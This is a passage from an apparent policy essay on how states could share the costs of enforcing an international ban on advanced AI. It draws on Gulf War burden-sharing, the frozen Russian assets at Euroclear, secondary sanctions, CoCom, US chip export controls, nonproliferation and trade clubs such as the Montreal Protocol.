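The same governments raised much more for the war that expelled Iraq from Kuwait in early 1991. *Allied Contributions in Support of Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (Conahan, 1991), a testimony to Congress, lists the pledges to the United States.

| Country | Pledge ($ billion) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 16.8 | 31% |
| Kuwait | 16.0 | 30% |
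| Japan | 10.1 | 19% |
| Germany | 6.6 | 12% |
| United Arab Emirates | 4.1 | 8% |
| South Korea | 0.4 | 1% |
| Others | 0.02 | less than 0.1% |
| Total | 54.0 | |

By mid-November 1991 these countries had paid 94% of the total in cash or in kind (mostly fuel, transport and equipment). The share of the war's cost they covered depends on what counts as a cost. Conahan put the full cost at more than $100 billion, but about half of that paid for American forces that the United States would have maintained anyway. The government estimated the extra cost of the war at $61 billion, which included equipment it did not intend to replace. It therefore needed only about $50 billion in new money, and Conahan expected the allies' contributions to cover its war spending for 1991 and 1992 in full. A treaty that promises to reimburse an enforcer would have to specify which of these costs it covers.

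Some of the largest payers resisted at first. According to a wartime Los Angeles Times opinion piece, *Our Ounce of Prevention Saves the Allies Billions*, a senior German official said the deployment "should be paid for by one nation", the United States. Japan first pledged $1 billion. The Heritage Foundation's *Keeping an Eye on the Allies* reported that both countries raised their offers substantially only after heavy American pressure.

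In *Burden-sharing in the Persian Gulf War* (1994), Bennett, Lepgold and Unger compared several explanations of why allies contribute. Olson's theory of collective action predicts that the largest states pay and the rest free-ride. Another theory holds that states pay according to how threatened they feel, which fits Kuwait, which Iraq had occupied, and Saudi Arabia, which had Iraqi forces on its border. Neither theory explains why Japan paid, since it was far from Iraq and could have expected the United States to act without its money. Bennett and colleagues concluded that the best explanation was Japan's dependence on the United States for its defence. They cautioned that this theory would predict payment from so dependent an ally more than from any other, so Japan's payment was weaker evidence for it than a less dependent country's would have been.

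Even willing payers disagreed about what they had promised. In January 1991, American officials understood that Japan would give the United States $9 billion. Japan then announced that the money was for the whole multinational force. Nobody had signed a written agreement. The yen had also fallen, so the pledge was worth only about $8.5 billion when parliament approved it. Japan eventually paid the United States $8.3 billion of its 1991 pledge, and President Bush accepted Japan's interpretation that July.

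An enforcer that others depend on can evidently collect a good deal of money after it has acted. A middle-power coalition would lack that leverage over its members, so it would need to agree on payment before acting.

### The Russian assets in Belgium

An enforcer may also face the risk of a very large loss, even if the loss never happens. In September 2026, Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for banks and governments, held €204 billion of Russian state assets, equal to about a third of Belgium's annual economic output. The EU had frozen these assets but not taken ownership of them.

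In 2025, EU governments considered using frozen Russian assets for a loan to Ukraine. Belgium wanted its partners to share the legal and financial risk in case a court ordered repayment or Russia retaliated. Belgian Prime Minister Bart De Wever was not satisfied with what they offered, and EU leaders dropped the plan in December. They instead borrowed €90 billion together on financial markets, as The Brussels Times' *Interest earnings on frozen Russian assets decreased last year* (2026) reports. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia supported the decision on condition that they would not have to pay.

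Belgium wanted to limit its worst-case loss. Suppose there was a 5% chance of having to repay €200 billion. The average loss would be €10 billion however governments divided it, but Belgium could lose the full €200 billion if it were liable alone. If all EU members shared the liability by economic size, Belgium, with about 3.5% of the EU's economy, could lose at most €7 billion. A government that assured Belgium the risk was negligible should have expected a guarantee to cost little. Its reluctance to give one suggests that it was less confident than it claimed, or that it couldn't get an open-ended commitment through parliament.

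On 3 March 2026, Russia's central bank challenged the EU's indefinite freeze before the EU's court in Luxembourg, according to the Bulgarian weekly Banker's *Euroclear облекчи правилата за притежателите на замразени руски ценни книжа* (2026). In May, a Moscow court upheld the bank's claim against Euroclear for 18.2 trillion roubles, about $249 billion, as the Greek newspaper Τα Νέα reported in *Δικαστήριο της Μόσχας δικαίωσε την Κεντρική Τράπεζα της Ρωσίας* (2026). Belgium had received nine notices of dispute under a 1989 investment treaty with the Soviet Union that it never cancelled, according to RTVI's *Российские олигархи хотят вернуть сотни миллиардов евро, замороженных в Брюсселе* (2026). Such notices can lead to binding arbitration.

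So far, Euroclear can easily afford the damage. Its October report put the direct costs of sanctions and Russian countermeasures in 2026 at €233 million, with another €27 million in lost business, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026). The frozen assets earned €3.6 billion over the same period. Most of that income goes to Ukraine through the EU, but Euroclear can use some of it to cover its costs, much as the village guards in Trentino kept a share of the fines. The income would not cover a demand for the whole €204 billion.

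Interest in using the assets revived that autumn. On 18 November the European Commission proposed lending Ukraine another €45 billion, and some members of the European Parliament wanted Russia to supply the money. Euroclear told them the next day that it had seen no proposal that adequately explained how member states would absorb the risk, according to the Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament* (2026). One campaigner proposed moving the assets to another European custodian and reimbursing everyone for resulting losses. When the newspaper asked how the EU would compensate Euroclear or Belgium, he said the EU would have to decide.

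### What members of an AI ban would have to share

An AI ban would create both regular costs and rare but enormous losses. Few estimates have been published, and MIRI discusses several of the costs without giving figures. The amounts below, some based on the 2025 price of H100 chips, give only a rough sense of scale.

| Cost | Who would bear most of it | An indication of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | States with large intelligence services, and the budget of the inspectorate | The IAEA's regular budget, which covers more than inspections, is a little over €400 million a year |
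| Lost chip sales | The United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands | $3.1 billion in revenue for every 100,000 H100s |
| Idle data centres | Mainly American and Chinese companies | About $620 million a year for 100,000 idle H100s, if they would have lasted five years |
| Retaliation | The states that act first or most visibly | €260 million for Euroclear in 2026, but potentially far more |

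The figure for lost sales overstates what to compensate. By the UN secretary-general's method, a lost sale to the violator doesn't count as a loss if another customer buys the chip, and a fund would replace lost profit rather than revenue. But if the ban reduced demand for chips everywhere, suppliers couldn't redirect their sales as easily. Governments would also have to pass some of the money on to companies. MIRI warns that companies at a disadvantage would lobby against joining, and a payment to the Dutch treasury would not stop ASML from doing so.

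Idle data centres are a cost of obeying the ban rather than of enforcing it. Owners could still use many of them for the beneficial work that MIRI would permit. Paying owners for unused chips could encourage them to buy more before the treaty took effect. A coalition could avoid this by paying only for chips installed before negotiations began. Members would also have to pay for the safer work that MIRI wants to fund for former AI developers.

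### Contributions, insurance and deposits

Assessed contributions, which members owe under a fixed scale, suit predictable expenses such as inspectors' salaries. Under the UN's scale, the United States pays 22% of the regular budget and China about 20%. If an AI coalition used those shares for a $15 billion payment to the Netherlands, the United States would owe $3.3 billion and China about $3 billion. A fixed scale spares members from bargaining over each payment during a crisis, but it doesn't guarantee that they pay. UN members can lose their General Assembly vote if they fall two years behind, yet the United States has often paid late. If China were the violator, it would presumably pay nothing, and the other members would have to cover its fifth of the fund.

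Insurance would be better suited to retaliation, although money could not make up for a missile strike. If the twenty middle powers in the earlier example had agreed to share losses from American tariffs equally, a country singled out by the United States would lose $1 billion a year instead of up to $20 billion, and the United States would gain much less from targeting it. Members would have to keep paying for as long as the tariffs lasted, and they would need a way to tell retaliation from an ordinary trade dispute, since a government could raise tariffs on Canadian timber and deny that AI had anything to do with it.

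Deposits would put the financial pressure on members that do nothing. Each state would place money with the coalition when it joined, keep earning interest on it, and forfeit it if it failed to carry out an agreed measure. If b is a state's benefit from a successful embargo, c its cost of joining and π its chance of being pivotal, joining is worth πb − c more than staying out. With a deposit of D at stake, the state will join if

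D ≥ c − πb.

If a state's benefit is $100 billion, its cost is $20 billion, and there is a 10% chance that its participation will make the difference, a deposit of $10 billion is enough. If the state is certain that its participation makes no difference, the deposit has to be $20 billion.

This penalty costs the other members nothing to impose. If they divided the forfeited money among themselves, they would gain from imposing it, so the threat would pass Barrett's test. But they would then also gain from finding a member at fault. It would be safer to use the money to compensate the states that had joined the embargo.

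Deposits can fail if the stakes rise after members have set the amount, as they would for the last supplier outside an embargo. A violator that expected ASI to give it world power could also offer to cover a member's lost deposit. For the United States or China, c could be so large in a confrontation with the other that no government would deposit a matching sum. States also have to agree to pay in, which brings back the free-rider problem when they join. Refunds like those in Palfrey and Rosenthal's game would at least protect states that paid in when too few others did.

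Somebody would also have to hold the money where its owner couldn't take it back. Russia's reserves at Euroclear have worked rather like a deposit, since Russia lost access to them after it invaded Ukraine. But Russia never agreed to that condition and is now contesting the freeze in court. A member that had accepted written terms in advance would have a much weaker legal case if it defaulted. The host country could still face lawsuits and retaliation, and would probably want the guarantee that Belgium, Euroclear's host, failed to get.

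## When one powerful state enforces and makes others follow

In the earlier chipmaking embargo example, the Netherlands would lose a net $15 billion by joining, so the other countries had to compensate it. The United States could instead threaten tariffs that would cost the Netherlands $20 billion if it stayed out. Joining would then cost the Netherlands less than refusing, and if it joined, the United States would pay nothing because it would not have to impose the tariffs. If the Netherlands refused anyway, the United States would have to either impose the tariffs, which would raise costs for its own importers, or back down.

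Political scientists use the term "hegemon" for a state powerful enough to enforce a treaty and make others follow it. A hegemon can carry much of the burden itself, as Olson and Zeckhauser expected of the largest member of an alliance, and it can punish governments that leave the work to others. Second-order free-riding then matters less, because no other country has to do the punishing.

### How secondary sanctions reach a foreign bank

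The United States often uses secondary sanctions to put this pressure on companies rather than governments. Suppose a violator wants to buy chips from a trader in Dubai and pay in dollars through a Turkish bank.

1. The US Treasury forbids American companies and banks to deal with the violator. This does not bind the Turkish bank.
2. The Treasury then warns that any foreign bank handling the violator's payments may lose its correspondent accounts. These are accounts at American banks, through which foreign banks settle most of their dollar payments, even when neither the buyer nor the seller is American.
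3. The Turkish bank compares what it earns from the violator with what it could lose.
4. If it continues, the Treasury can close its accounts or freeze its American assets. Other banks may then avoid it for fear of the same penalty.

If a violator's business is worth $20 million a year to a Turkish bank and the bank's dollar business is worth $500 million, the bank should drop the violator as soon as it sees more than a 4% chance of losing its dollar accounts. This holds even if the Turkish government does not support the sanctions.

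Access to the American market gives the United States similar power over industrial companies. The French oil company Total was developing an Iranian gas field when the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. Total said it could not risk American sanctions because American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing. It withdrew from the project, although France still supported the deal.

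Secondary sanctions could also push the last supplier outside a chip embargo to join it. In the earlier example, that supplier could earn $150 million by staying out, which is far less than it would lose if it were shut out of the American market. The threat is credible because cutting off one small supplier would cost the United States very little.

### Where the threat stops working

Governments can forbid their companies to obey another state's sanctions. In August 2018, the EU extended its blocking statute, which prohibits European companies from complying with certain American sanctions, to cover the sanctions on Iran. Total left Iran that month anyway. A company can always give a commercial reason for leaving, and the fine for breaking the statute is usually much smaller than the loss of dollar business.

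Britain, France and Germany also set up a company, INSTEX, to settle trade with Iran without dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023. Few companies with American business wanted to use it.

China has had more success in working around American sanctions. In 2012, the United States cut off the Bank of Kunlun, a small Chinese bank, for serving Iranian banks. Kunlun had little American business to lose and continued to handle China's trade with Iran, and the Treasury had almost nothing left to threaten it with. China could use a similar bank for payments to a violator of the AI ban while its larger banks kept their dollar accounts. China has also had its own system for international payments in yuan since 2015.

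Some banks are too large to cut off. If the United States excluded the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the world's largest bank by assets, American importers would struggle to pay their suppliers, and other banks could suffer heavy losses. The Chinese government knows this, so it has less reason to believe such a threat than the Turkish government would have.

### CoCom's rules and exceptions

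During the Cold War, the United States led an embargo on exports of advanced technology to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. The committee began work in Paris in January 1950 and eventually had 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. Members agreed on lists of goods to withhold, and every decision had to be unanimous. CoCom was not based on a treaty and had no power to punish members.

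American aid initially gave CoCom's members a reason to cooperate. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, compares that aid with the trade Western Europe stood to lose. In 1949, Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in aid and did about $1.8 billion of trade with Eastern Europe. By 1955, aid had fallen to $2 billion and trade had grown to almost $2.5 billion. An American law, the Battle Act, provided for ending aid to countries that sold restricted goods to the communist bloc, but the United States never did so. The president could waive the penalty, and an exception approved by CoCom gave him grounds for a waiver.

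ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* attributes this leverage to allies' trust in American security guarantees and the committee's legitimacy, as well as to aid. Members kept taking part after aid declined, which suggests that they valued the committee for other reasons.

A member could ask CoCom for an exception to make a single sale of a listed item. The annual value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. In 1978, CoCom approved 1,035 exceptions, 500 of them for American exporters. The United States demanded the strictest controls but accounted for the most exceptions, partly because its companies dominated the computer industry and computers were often on the list. Its partners asked for more exceptions as well.

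Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992) examines how the allies built and maintained this cooperation. Drawing on that book, Jennifer Lind and Mastanduno judge in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow list of militarily important goods. The United States generally deferred at that time to allies who wanted fewer restrictions, so its leadership depended on restraint as well as pressure.

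### Pressure on CoCom's members

The United States abandoned that restraint in a dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan restricted exports of equipment for the pipeline, and he later extended the restrictions to European companies using American technology. European governments told their companies to fulfil their contracts anyway. Britain was particularly angry because the United States was still selling wheat to the Soviet Union. Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions in November 1982.

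The United States did better against a single company. In 1987, the public learned that Toshiba Machine, a Japanese manufacturer, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, had sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling equipment that CoCom prohibited. A Leningrad shipyard used it to make quieter propellers, which made submarines much harder for NATO to detect. Lind and Mastanduno report that Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests but reconsidered after learning that French companies were selling similar machines. This is an example of the assurance problem, because Toshiba's restraint had depended on that of its competitors.

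In 1988, Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary for three years and barred both parent companies from American government contracts for the same period. Japan had already tightened its export law. Unlike the pipeline ban, these penalties threatened valuable sales without requiring a confrontation with all of Western Europe.

It is hard to measure how much CoCom delayed the Soviet Union. A US defence official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet spying and illegal purchases had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy's inability to use and spread foreign technology probably mattered more than the embargo. A few years' delay was useful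 in an arms race, but an AI ban would have to prevent a violator from ever reaching its goal.

### Controls on AI chips

The closest current example is the American attempt to keep the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment used to make them, out of China. The rules have changed repeatedly.

| Date | Change in the American rules |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and equipment for making advanced chips |
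| October 2023 | Cover weaker chips designed to meet the first limits, and require licences for 43 more countries |
| December 2024 | Add high-bandwidth memory and 24 types of chipmaking equipment |
| April 2025 | Require a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China |
| August 2025 | Allow H20 sales again |
| January 2026 | Allow sales of the more powerful H200, case by case |
| November 2026 | Restrict chips for foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies |

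The United States can also control products made abroad. Its foreign direct product rule requires a licence for certain foreign goods made with American technology. Almost every chip factory uses some American equipment or design software, so a manufacturer that ignored the rule could lose tools it needs. This gives Washington the same kind of hold over chipmakers that it has over banks through dollar accounts.

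### How the Netherlands and Japan joined

China could still have bought equipment from the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), American pressure had already blocked a Chinese purchase of ASML's most advanced machine in 2019. In January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict exports of more equipment. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch did so only "under significant duress", with American control over foreign products as an implicit threat.

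American companies had already begun to lose sales. Lam Research, an equipment maker, expected the October 2022 rules to cost it $2–2.5 billion in 2023. These losses made the American request more persuasive, which fits Martin's finding that countries are more likely to join sanctions when the leading country accepts substantial costs.

The Japanese controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch controls in September. Chinese companies stockpiled machines before then. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, and was about a third in 2025. Tokyo Electron earned more than 40% of its revenue from China in the year to March 2024. Both companies lost sales of restricted equipment, but neither lost the Chinese market as a whole.

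A bipartisan American bill, the MATCH Act, would increase ASML's losses. It would give allied governments a 150-day ultimatum and bar ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China, which IO+ says would put up to $9 billion in sales at risk. ASML could also face Chinese penalties for obeying foreign sanctions. In November 2026, the Dutch government formally rejected the bill, citing sovereignty and economic risks (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The Dutch government accepted narrower controls under pressure but is resisting broader ones, much as CoCom's members did.

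### What Nvidia lost

China once provided at least a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. After the April 2025 restriction, the company disclosed a $5.5 billion charge, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Nvidia eventually lost its entire share of the Chinese market. Yet in early 2026 the company announced 73% growth in quarterly revenue. Because demand elsewhere was so strong, the lost Chinese sales overstate what the controls cost Nvidia.

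The United States relaxed the controls further in December 2025, when Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. The licensing rule adopted in January limits shipments to half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The chips must pass through the United States for testing, and the government collects a 25% duty on them.

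By May, the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but guidance from Beijing held them back, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. China wanted its companies to use domestic chips and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in the American ones. About 600,000 H200s were later waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. On 17 November, the company said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why, The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports.

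China's reluctance to buy American chips means fewer of them in its data centres now, but it also supports a domestic industry that the United States will find harder to control. Lind and Mastanduno argue that export controls may even speed up Chinese innovation, because Chinese companies, unlike Soviet ones, are good at adapting the technology they obtain.

### Smuggling and rented chips

Smugglers have brought some of the restricted chips into China. Lind and Mastanduno cite a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of smuggled Nvidia chips in China after the Trump administration tightened the rules in 2025. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, most likely about 140,000. American officials say that buyers can set up a shell company in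 days and that investigators may need years to expose it.

The controls evidently restrict buyers, who would be unlikely to take these risks if they could easily get equivalent chips at home. Controls meant to slow a competitor can succeed despite considerable smuggling, but the MIRI agreement would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, and 140,000 smuggled chips would be enough for thousands of clusters of that size.

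Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. Under the November 2026 rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if a data centre starts using them for Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

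The rule puts pressure on governments too. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and the Commerce Department says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. So a government with no interest in controlling chips would have a reason to help enforce the American rules.

The bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year. Nvidia expects no effect on total revenue because it has a backlog of orders, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). China has promised unspecified countermeasures. It supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium and several other critical minerals, and has restricted their export before in response to American controls.

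### American power and the spread of nuclear weapons

Some opponents of an AI treaty think American power would be more useful than an agreement. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion column in the Washington Free Beacon, argues that the United States has limited the spread of nuclear weapons far more than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has. Most American allies went without a bomb because they expected the United States to defend them, while four countries have acquired one since the treaty was ratified.

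Those four are presumably India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Israel probably had its first weapons by 1967, before the NPT opened for signature. Only North Korea ever joined the treaty, and it later withdrew. These cases show that the NPT could not control countries that stayed outside or left, but they are weaker evidence of its effect on the many that remained.

American protection and pressure mattered. In the mid-1970s, South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium for weapons, but it gave up the purchase after the United States threatened the two countries' wider relationship, including their alliance. In 1976, international inspectors found irregularities in Taiwan's nuclear programme, and the United States then pressed Taiwan to end its work on extracting plutonium. Taiwan's government had far more to fear from losing American support than from the inspectors.

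Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that the threat of American sanctions has deterred countries that depend on the United States from starting weapons programmes. The countries that went ahead anyway tended to be less dependent, so the sanctions the United States actually imposed often failed, and their record leaves out the threat's main successes.

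The treaty also helped the United States exert this pressure. It gave inspectors access and set a standard that other countries had accepted, so the United States could appeal to more than its own preference when it demanded that a country stop. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, cooperated to make other countries accept the treaty. On this account, the NPT relied on two dominant enforcers.

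The MIRI agreement would rely on the United States and China in much the same way. MIRI notes that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with one or both of them. It expects that no outside country could make state-of-the-art AI chips if the two powers and their close allies cooperated. However, an AI ban would require both enforcers to give up ASI themselves, whereas the two superpowers kept their own nuclear weapons while denying them to others.

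### If the enforcer changes its mind

A dominant state may stop enforcing when another goal becomes more important. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance, so it waived its nuclear sanctions and gave Pakistan billions of dollars in aid while Pakistan continued its weapons programme. By the time the United States cut off most of the aid in 1990, Soviet troops had left and Pakistan was able to build a nuclear bomb.

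Chip controls have changed even faster. The Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again by August, reportedly in return for Chinese concessions on critical minerals. Officials also disagreed about the November 2026 rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that, according to the official announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. The department had previously advised that its export regulations did not cover renting out computing power. If a foreign company gives up Chinese customers to satisfy Washington, a later policy may therefore let American competitors win them back.

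Allies may also suspect that the dominant state is using the rules for its own advantage. The November rule exempts chips sent to American-owned companies in the five newly controlled countries if the companies meet reporting requirements, and the United States collects a duty on the H200 sales it permits. There may be good security reasons for treating American companies differently, but it still puts their competitors in Malaysia or Brazil at a disadvantage. Foreign manufacturers can respond by avoiding American parts. Lind and Mastanduno report that the US share of the world satellite market fell from 63% to 41% between 1998 and 2005, as export restrictions encouraged customers to do this. The American government loses leverage as more companies do the same with AI chips.

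The arrangement is weakest if the United States itself breaks the ban. Other countries could not use dollar accounts or American software against it. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could withhold chipmaking machines, chips or memory, but all four depend on the United States for their defence and would need great confidence in one another to try. China could restrict mineral exports, which might slow an American project but would not affect the chips already in the project's data centres.

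## Trade restrictions that members gain from applying

If the United States broke an AI ban, no stronger state could make the others act against it. A group of countries might still penalise it, or any other outsider, if each of them was better off applying the penalty than not. Economists have proposed using trade for this, with treaty members trading freely with one another and restricting trade with countries that stay out. They call such a group a club because its members can keep outsiders from enjoying some of its benefits. Outsiders would still be safer if the ban held, but they would lose trade.

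### Why a country might profit from a penalty

A state may gain from imposing a tariff, whereas joining an embargo loses it sales. When a large economy taxes imports, foreign exporters often cut their prices to keep their customers. They then bear part of the tax, while the importing government collects all of it. Consumers still pay more, and above a certain rate their losses outweigh the gains, so a country gains only if its tariff is moderate and it buys enough to influence prices.

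The World Trade Organization (WTO) relies on penalties that the injured state is willing to impose. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) gives the example of American steel tariffs that the WTO ruled illegal. The European Union prepared tariffs in response on goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a contested state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, shortly before the European ones were due to start. Barrett points out that trade rules are easier to enforce than an agreement on a public good, because trade takes place between two countries and either can retaliate directly against the other. A club tries to gain that advantage by making trade depend on a country's contribution to the public good.

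### The tipping point

The following example uses a model from Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, with invented numbers. Ten countries consider a ban, and obeying it costs each of them 7 more than its own compliance brings it. Every member puts a tariff on every outsider, which costs the outsider 2 and earns the member 0.5. If k other countries have joined, the next one gains

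2k + 0.5(9 − k) − 7

by joining too. It avoids the tariffs of k members, collects tariffs from the 9 − k countries still outside, and pays the 7.

That assumes outsiders don't retaliate. If they put their own tariffs on members but trade freely with each other, and each trade war costs each side 1.5, the gain from joining is 1.5k − 1.5(9 − k) − 7.

| Other countries already in | Gain from joining, no retaliation | Gain from joining, with retaliation |
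|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | −20.5 |
| 1 | −1 | −17.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −14.5 |
| 6 | 6.5 | −2.5 |
| 7 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 11 | 6.5 |

Without retaliation, a third country wants to join once two have, and then a fourth. With retaliation, a country wants to join only after seven others have. Both cases have one equilibrium in which every country joins and another in which none does, separated by the tipping point.

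A minimum participation clause can get membership past the tipping point. The treaty takes effect only when enough countries have ratified it, so the first to sign don't start a trade war alone. In the threshold games in earlier sections, each country hoped that others would meet the threshold. Here, a country does better inside the treaty than outside once membership passes the tipping point, so it has no reason to free-ride.

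### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known treaty of this kind is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It is widely credited with preventing hundreds of millions of cases of skin cancer, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

Article 4 restricted trade with countries that had not joined. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from them within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and later had to stop exporting the chemicals to them. The article also provided for a ban on importing products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. Members considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, but dropped the idea after experts found it impracticable. Members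 could exempt a non-member that showed it was obeying the limits, so the restrictions penalized countries for free-riding rather than for not signing.

The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 countries, together accounting for two thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. It took effect on 1 January 1989.

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund covered their costs. Rich countries paid into the fund in proportion to their UN dues and had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China and India made CFCs themselves and had huge home markets, so the trade ban threatened them less than it did smaller exporters. Both had joined by 1992.

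According to Barrett, members never had to impose the trade restrictions, because the threat was enough. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), Barrett wrote that the threat was credible because of leakage, where production might move to countries outside the treaty as members cut their own. A member that closed its market to those countries protected both the ozone layer and its own manufacturers. When Russia later threatened not to comply, the other members hinted that they would restrict its trade, and Barrett thinks this worked.

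He also thinks the fund made the threat fair. Without it, rich countries would have been punishing poor ones for refusing to pay for something that benefited them little.

There is some evidence of tipping. Barrett and Dannenberg cite a 2015 study by Wagner, which found that the trade restriction caused countries to adopt the Montreal Protocol once others had. South Korea at first expanded its CFC production, but it joined in 1992 after realising that it could lose export markets, according to Duncan Brack's history of the treaty's trade measures.

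### Whether cheap substitutes did most of the work

Many people have a simpler explanation for the treaty's success, which is that CFCs turned out to be cheap to replace and rich countries wanted to replace them. The treaty originally required countries only to halve their use of CFCs. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that these terms would cost the United States $21 billion and, even if no other country acted, bring it more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries had made their early cuts in CFCs voluntarily, and that the treaty largely confirmed what they would have done anyway. Barrett accepts that conditions were unusually favourable. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market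 to replace the one it closed.

This explains the behaviour of the United States and Europe very well, but it is a weaker explanation for countries like South Korea, which were building CFC plants when the treaty was signed. The trade ban and the fund probably mattered more to them. Cheap substitutes also make a trade threat more effective. If the cost of joining in the example fell from 7 to 2, even the first country to join would gain, as long as nobody retaliated.

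How well this carries over to ASI depends on what a government wants from it. A government that wants better medicines and more productive companies could get much of that from AI systems that a ban would permit. A government that wants military dominance has no such substitute, so a trade penalty would have to be far larger to change its mind.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Greenhouse gases are a harder test because they are expensive to cut. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus modelled a club whose members each set a minimum price on carbon emissions and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He rejected the more common idea of taxing imports according to the emissions from making them, because most emissions don't come from making exports. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates, so a duty on the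 carbon content of those exports would put almost no pressure on American coal plants.

He calculates that if all other rich countries had joined a club with a carbon price of $25 per ton, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining if the club had no tariff, but gain $44.1 billion if it had a 4% tariff. About $37 billion of its income inside the club would come from taxing the countries still outside.

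Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. With no tariff, no region joined.

| Carbon price per ton | What happened at different tariffs |
|---|---|
| $12.50 | All or most regions join even at very low tariffs |
| $25 | At 1%, six regions stay out; from about 2%, the club achieves full participation |
| $50 | At 2%, membership keeps changing and averages about three regions; at 6%, all but two join |
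| $100 | At 9%, membership keeps changing and averages about four regions; even 10% does not bring in everyone |

The club fails at a carbon price of $100 because the cost of joining rises steeply with the price, while the cost of staying out depends only on trade. An AI ban would resemble the $12.50 club for most countries, since they have no ASI project to give up, but it would be more like the $100 club for the United States and China.

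Nordhaus left out side payments because he thought they would destabilise the club. If three regions have a surplus of 300 and a majority can decide how to share it, two of them can abandon an equal split and take 110 each, leaving 80 for the third. Payments and trade penalties can coexist, as they did under the Montreal Protocol, but its fund followed an agreed scale and covered only the costs of compliance. Nordhaus's model also has no threshold beyond which damage becomes catastrophic. He warned that if there were one, many different combinations of countries could prevent the disaster, and the club might survive one member leaving but not several.

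The gains from tariffs are uncertain too. After the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018 and 2019, several teams of economists found that American importers had paid almost all of the increase. If foreign exporters don't cut their prices, applying the penalty costs members money, and the club loses much of its advantage over an ordinary embargo.

### If outsiders retaliate

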